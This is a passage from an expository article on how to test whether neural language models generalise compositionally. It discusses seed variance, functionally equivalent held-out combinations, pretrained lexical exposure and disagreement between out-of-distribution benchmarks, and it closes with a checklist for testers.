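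So the networks could learn the hard case from a little evidence but failed even the easy case when they had none. Missing evidence may not fully explain the failures, because Ontañón and colleagues had raised the score on the same hard case to 30% just by changing the form of the answer.

Researchers disagree about whether people would pass such a test. Jabbar and colleagues discuss an experiment by Kim and Smolensky (2024), in which people learned an invented language whose adjectives modified only objects. When tested, they used adjectives with subjects more often than chance, which Kim and Smolensky take as a sign that the COGS test is fair. Jabbar and colleagues reply that adults come to the task with a lifetime of language experience. T5, a pretrained model, also had some prior exposure to language, and it scored 76% on the hard case. Failing the hard case is therefore reasonable evidence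 that a network doesn't generalise as people do, but weak evidence about what its architecture can learn.

### One training run can mislead

Even on a fair test, one training run may not represent the method. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times. The copies began with the same pretrained weights and differed only in the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the training examples. The table gives their accuracy on MultiNLI and on the conflict cases of HANS, where relying on repeated words leads to the wrong answer.

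| Test | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MultiNLI | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
| Lexical overlap | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| – subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| – passives | 0% | 1% | 4% |
| Subsequence | 1% | 5% | 14% |
| Constituent | 3% | 13% | 24% |

The BERT in the original HANS study got every swapped sentence wrong, the bottom of this range. With another seed, the study could have reported 66% accuracy and concluded that BERT had learned a good deal about subjects and objects. On passives, however, any of the 100 copies would have given much the same result. You can't tell from the i.i.d. scores which cases will vary between copies.

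The scores on swapped sentences have a standard deviation of 17 percentage points. If a tester trains five copies of each of two architectures with this much variation, the difference between their averages has a standard error of

17 × √(1/5 + 1/5) = 10.8 points,

so even a gap of 20 points could easily be chance. (This is a rough guide, because the scores are not evenly spread around their mean.)

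A single success can still be informative. McCoy and colleagues cite an experiment with 5,000 recurrent networks in which most failed a test of composition but a few generalised well, which shows that the architecture can represent a solution but training seldom finds it. Someone deciding whether to use a particular trained model should test that copy, because the average over seeds matters little to them.

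### New sequences that compute old functions

A model may pass a test on a held-out combination because that combination is equivalent to one it saw in training. For example, the SCAN commands "jump after walk" and "walk and jump" have the same answer. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) call such sequences of operations composition equivalent, and found that this equivalence accounts for much of the apparent success of models that learn only from final answers.

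Consider three operations on a string of letters. "Filter" keeps the vowels, "mode" returns the most common letter, and "sort" puts the letters in alphabetical order. There are six possible orders:

| Order of operations | "banana" | "pepper" |
|---|---|---|
| filter, mode, sort | a | e |
| filter, sort, mode | a | e |
| sort, filter, mode | a | e |
| mode, filter, sort | a | nothing |
| mode, sort, filter | a | nothing |
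| sort, mode, filter | a | nothing |

The first three orders return the most common vowel. The last three return the most common letter if it is a vowel and nothing otherwise. The six orders therefore implement only two different functions, and both give the same output for words whose most common letter is a vowel, such as "banana".

The degree of shared equivalence is the share of test sequences that compute the same function as at least one training sequence:

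δ = (test sequences with an equivalent in training) / (all test sequences).

If the training set contains the first two orders and the test set contains the other four, only one of the four test sequences, "sort, filter, mode", has an equivalent in training, so δ is 1/4. Moving "mode, filter, sort" into training leaves three test sequences, all with equivalents, and δ rises to 1. A model could then pass by learning two functions and detecting whether "filter" or "mode" comes first. That takes some generalisation, but it doesn't require carrying out the three operations in turn.

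Pruthi and colleagues trained small Transformers on six string operations, including these three. "Direct" models saw only the final output, while "step-by-step" models also saw the output of every operation. In the main experiment, each sequence used all six operations once, and the test consisted of new orders. Accuracy for the direct models rose with the degree of sharing:

| Shared equivalence | 0% | 20% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 100% |
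|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.4% | 6.2% | 10.0% | 22.0% | 44.9% | 78.2% |

The pretrained model Gemma 3 1B followed the same trend after fine-tuning. But having an equivalent in training was not enough for the models to solve a sequence reliably. They scored 10% at the halfway point, and would have scored 40% if they had solved 80% of the sequences with an equivalent in training. Pruthi and colleagues found that accuracy was often lower for small groups of equivalent sequences, which gave the models few examples to learn from.

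The result depends on how closely two sequences must match to count as equivalent. Pruthi and colleagues ran pairs of sequences on 1,000 random strings and linked them if their outputs matched on at least 1% of the strings. They also tried stricter thresholds:

| Outputs must match on | Accuracy, nothing shared | Accuracy, everything shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of strings | 4% | 70% |
| 25% | 8% | 73% |
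| 50% | 28% | 84% |
| 75% | 68% | 88% |
| 95% | 84% | 91% |

At first sight, the last row undermines the argument, since the models scored 84% with nothing shared. But under a 95% threshold, a test sequence can still match a training sequence on, say, 90% of strings. A model that simply reused the closest training function could score up to the threshold in each row. All the scores in the middle column except the first fall below that limit, which is what one would expect from a model that reuses whole functions. (For the first row, Pruthi and colleagues give 4% in one place and 1% in another.)

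A second dataset removed equivalence by using random letter substitutions, such as a → q and b → f, so almost every sequence of operations produced a different function. Direct models scored 0% on new sequences of every length from two to six. When the researchers added an operation that does nothing, the score became nearly perfect, because moving that operation around creates new sequences without changing the answer. Six substitutions and one such operation can be arranged in 5,040 orders, but these produce only 720 functions. A benchmark that uses "do nothing" steps as padding can therefore produce false passes.

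Geiger and colleagues would call the test behind the 0% score unfair, because direct models are never shown the result of a single substitution. But the training data can be enough for a learner to work out the answers if it assumes that each substitution is fixed and reversible. Suppose the data includes P then R, Q then R, and Q then S. The learner can work out P then S by applying "P then R", undoing "Q then R" and applying "Q then S", because the steps involving Q and R cancel. The direct models did not find this solution, though finding it may be a lot to expect of them.

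The same check helps explain an odd result on SCAN. In Lake and Baroni's "turn left" experiment, the median network made errors with "turn left" and "turn left thrice" but none with "turn left twice", which has the same answer as the training command "turn opposite left". At least 399 of the 1,208 test commands have the same answer as a training command. This may be why "jump right and turn left twice" was easier than "jump right and turn left". The "jump" split has no such leak, because "jump" itself is the only training command that produces the jump action.

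### Coverage and intermediate steps

Step-by-step models did far better. They were almost perfect on new sequences in both datasets, as long as those sequences had the same length as in training. They became much less reliable at other lengths, which Pruthi and colleagues attribute mainly to module coverage: how similarly training and test distribute the operations over positions and over neighbouring pairs. They measure the shift in positions by

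D_pos = (1/k) × Σ_j KL(test_j ‖ train_j),

where k is the length of the sequence, and test_j and train_j are the shares of each operation in position j. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, sums p·ln(p/q) over the operations, where p is an operation's share in the test and q its share in training.

Suppose the first position holds "sort" in 90% of training sequences and "shift" in the other 10%, and the test reverses these shares. The divergence for this position is 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1) = 1.76. It would be 0 if the shares were the same, and infinite if an operation came first in the test but never in training.

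Accuracy fell as D_pos grew, for both direct and step-by-step models. On the string operations, part of the drop occurred because the most skewed training sets also contained fewer distinct sequences, as few as 50 instead of 360. When Pruthi and colleagues corrected for this, the effect of position shrank but remained. On the letter substitutions, the correction made hardly any difference. A tester who finds a drop on new combinations should therefore check whether those combinations also put familiar parts in unfamiliar positions.

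A model that works step by step can also get the final answer right for the wrong reason. On the string operations, models sometimes wrote incorrect intermediate results and then a correct final output. This did not happen with the letter substitutions, where there was no other way to get the right answer. Grading the intermediate results can reveal false passes that grading only the final answer would miss.

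Pruthi and colleagues looked for the same effect in LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, by having Llama 3 8B predict what programs would print. The benchmark contains several solutions to each problem, which do the same thing but are often written quite differently. The researchers chose nine functions with six programs each and fine-tuned the model on 100,000 examples. They included four of the six programs in the training set for either zero, five or all nine functions, then tested the model on programs it had not seen.

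Accuracy on the remaining programs rose substantially when training included other programs for the same function, and only slightly when it did not. Replacing the functions' names with random strings made no difference, so the model was not just matching names. The model did well on the function "distanceTraveled" only after training on equivalent programs. Accuracy on a few other functions, such as "minLength", improved without such training, perhaps because the training data contained similar functions under other names.

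A model that recognises what a program is for can predict its output without following the code, but it would fail on a program that does something new. The LiveCodeBench result is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it, because solutions to one problem may be similar in ways other than their function. Pruthi and colleagues don't claim that equivalence is the only cause. They recommend calling a combination new only if it computes a function that no training combination computes.

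### Words that pretraining has already shown

A pretrained model can pass a test of held-out combinations because it saw those combinations during pretraining. The COGS training set never uses "hedgehog" as an object, but a model trained on a large part of the web has surely seen sentences about people seeing hedgehogs. Kim, Linzen and Smolensky (2022), in *Uncontrolled Lexical Exposure Leads to Overestimation of Compositional Generalization in Pretrained Models*, compare this to a test in which children hear about one "wug" and have to name two of them. The made-up word matters because a child asked about a "slug" could answer "slugs" from memory.

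They replaced the controlled words in COGS in two ways and fine-tuned T5 on each version. One version used invented strings such as "bahufowu", which a search confirmed were absent from T5's pretraining data. The other used new symbols added to the model's vocabulary, each represented by a new list of numbers (an embedding). To check whether the replacements were simply hard to process, they also tested them in the roles they had in training. The table leaves out the cases with new sentence structures.

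| Controlled words | Familiar roles | New roles |
|---|---|---|
| Real words | 97% | 96% |
| Invented strings (four versions) | 70–78% | 74–80% |
| New symbols, random numbers | 79% | 37% |
| New symbols, average of existing numbers | 38% | 7% |

With all the cases included, the score fell from 83% with real words to 64–69% with invented strings and 6–32% with new symbols. Kim and colleagues conclude that earlier work had overestimated how well pretrained models generalise. But their control makes the drop with invented strings hard to interpret. T5 did no worse with these strings in new roles than in familiar ones, so they seem to have been difficult in any role. With random new symbols, accuracy was 42 points lower in new roles, which is a real failure to generalise.

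Even that failure may be partly a side effect of the method. With the new symbols, a smaller T5 scored 75% without pretraining, 79% after pretraining on 100 million tokens, and 28% after full pretraining. Full pretraining had apparently made the network dependent on a particular kind of word representation. A systematic solution should work with any symbol the model has learned to use, so the result counts against T5. But ordinary users will give it unfamiliar strings of letters much more often than new embeddings.

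Jabbar and colleagues defend using pretrained models on COGS, arguing that pretraining supplies missing evidence about English and is very unlikely to include COGS's formulas. Kim and colleagues had anticipated this argument. They hold that if a model saw "hedgehog" as a grammatical object during pretraining, it can at most show that it adapts to a new output format, not that it can infer one use of a word from another. Both positions are reasonable, so a tester needs to decide in advance which ability to test.

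Similar doubts apply to models that match images with text. Peng, Uselis and colleagues say in *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest* that it is unclear whether rising scores reflect generalisation or memory of combinations from training. In their synthetic dataset, accuracy fell steadily as the test moved from combinations the model had seen to ones it had not.

### When OOD tests disagree

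A good score on one OOD test can mean little if that test does not break the relevant shortcut. Štefánik and colleagues compared how different tests rank models with how the models rank by shortcut reliance. Without ties, two rankings with a Kendall's τ correlation put (1 + τ)/2 of all model pairs in the same order. The i.i.d. test (τ = 0.70) therefore agreed with the shortcut-reliance ranking on about 85% of pairs, SearchQA (τ = 0.25) on about 62%, and NaturalQuestions (τ = 0.09) on about 55%, compared with 50% expected by chance.

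A high τ also does not guarantee that the top-scoring model depends least on shortcuts. NewsQA had a τ of 0.75, yet choosing the top model by NewsQA or NaturalQuestions could select one that depended 23% more on shortcuts. Averaging all five OOD datasets gave a τ of 0.76, no better than the best single dataset. Štefánik and colleagues suspect that the two weak datasets mostly test whether a model can handle their unusual formats, such as SearchQA's markers between sections of text. They measured only five known shortcuts in one type of task, so the datasets might still reveal other weaknesses.

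Tests of compositional generalisation also rank models differently. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (Sun, Williams and Hupkes, 2023) compared how 18 splits of four datasets ranked six models. The average τ between two splits was 0.22, and only 10 of the 153 pairs exceeded 0.7. Random variation between seeds cannot explain this, because a split compared with itself across seeds averaged 0.76. T5 and BART, both pretrained, scored similarly on the held-out combinations in COGS (83% and 79%), but on SCAN's "jump" split T5 scored 95% and BART 0.4%.

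Sun and colleagues also found that two splits of the same dataset tended to agree more than two splits that held out the same kind of combination in different datasets. Splits of human-written data agreed more (0.54) than splits of artificial data (0.22). With only six models, each τ is a rough estimate, but the pattern suggests that a "compositionality" score often reflects the dataset as much as the model's compositional ability.

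Comparing OOD tests is difficult partly because better models tend to do better on all of them. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, removed this common factor with partial correlations. They saved checkpoints of a model during fine-tuning and scored each one on i.i.d. data and on every OOD test. They then predicted each OOD score from the i.i.d. score and calculated the residual, which is the actual score minus the predicted one. The partial correlation of tests A and B is the correlation between their residuals.

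An invented example with four checkpoints and straight-line predictions shows the difference:

| i.i.d. score | Test A | Predicted A | Residual A | Test B | Predicted B | Residual B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 57 | 55 | +2 | 49 | 50 | −1 |
| 70 | 58 | 60 | −2 | 55 | 54 | +1 |
| 80 | 63 | 65 | −2 | 59 | 58 | +1 |
| 90 | 72 | 70 | +2 | 61 | 62 | −1 |

The raw scores on A and B have a correlation of 0.85, but their partial correlation, controlling for i.i.d. score, is −1. Whenever the model does better on A than its i.i.d. score predicts, it does worse than predicted on B.

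Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned two families of language models, OPT and OLMo 2, on up to 128 natural language inference examples and tested them on seven other datasets. They found no stable pattern, since two tests could have a positive partial correlation for one model and a negative one for another. The largest OPT model, trained on SNLI, scored 96.1% on SNLI and 86.0% on MultiNLI but only 49.7% on PAWS, where guessing would score 50%. The largest OLMo 2 model did much better than OPT on PAWS (69.6%) but much worse on a set of science questions (60.7% against 76.8%).

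Boglioni and colleagues conclude that researchers need several OOD tests, and the scores just quoted support this well. The partial correlations are somewhat harder to interpret because they describe fluctuations during fine-tuning on very few examples, and some of those fluctuations may be noise.

Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, fine-tuned more than 31,000 image networks and tested them on 172 pairs of i.i.d. and OOD datasets. In some pairs, OOD accuracy rose steadily with i.i.d. accuracy. In others, networks with almost equal i.i.d. scores had very different OOD scores. In the rest, either every network failed the OOD test or the two scores were unrelated. The best predictor of accuracy on one OOD dataset was accuracy on other OOD datasets.

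Wenzel and colleagues compared different networks on the same data and never saw a dataset pair in which better i.i.d. accuracy systematically went with worse OOD accuracy. Zech and colleagues had produced that pattern with their pneumonia detector by strengthening the shortcut in the training data. An i.i.d. score may therefore be a reasonable guide for choosing between networks but a poor one for choosing between training datasets.

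### A checklist for running or judging a test

1. State the intended rule before seeing any results. Check that the training data contains enough evidence for it, and if not, add the missing evidence in a second version of the test, as Jabbar and colleagues did with "beside".
2. Name the suspected shortcut precisely enough to predict its answer to every test example, and work out what score it would earn.
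3. Train the same model on a control split, a random split with the same amount of training data. If it fails there too, new combinations are not the main problem.
4. Include matched cases. For unfamiliar words, this means testing them in familiar roles too.
5. Train with several seeds, and report the lowest and highest scores as well as the average. Before using a particular model, test that copy.
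6. Use several OOD sets that break different regularities, and report each score separately.
7. Check that the combinations are new in function as well as in form, by running training and test combinations on the same inputs and counting how often the outputs match. With a pretrained model, ask what it may already have read, and try invented words.
8. Read a sample of the errors to see whether they match the shortcut or have a duller cause, such as stopping too early or a misplaced bracket. Read some correct answers too, including any intermediate steps.
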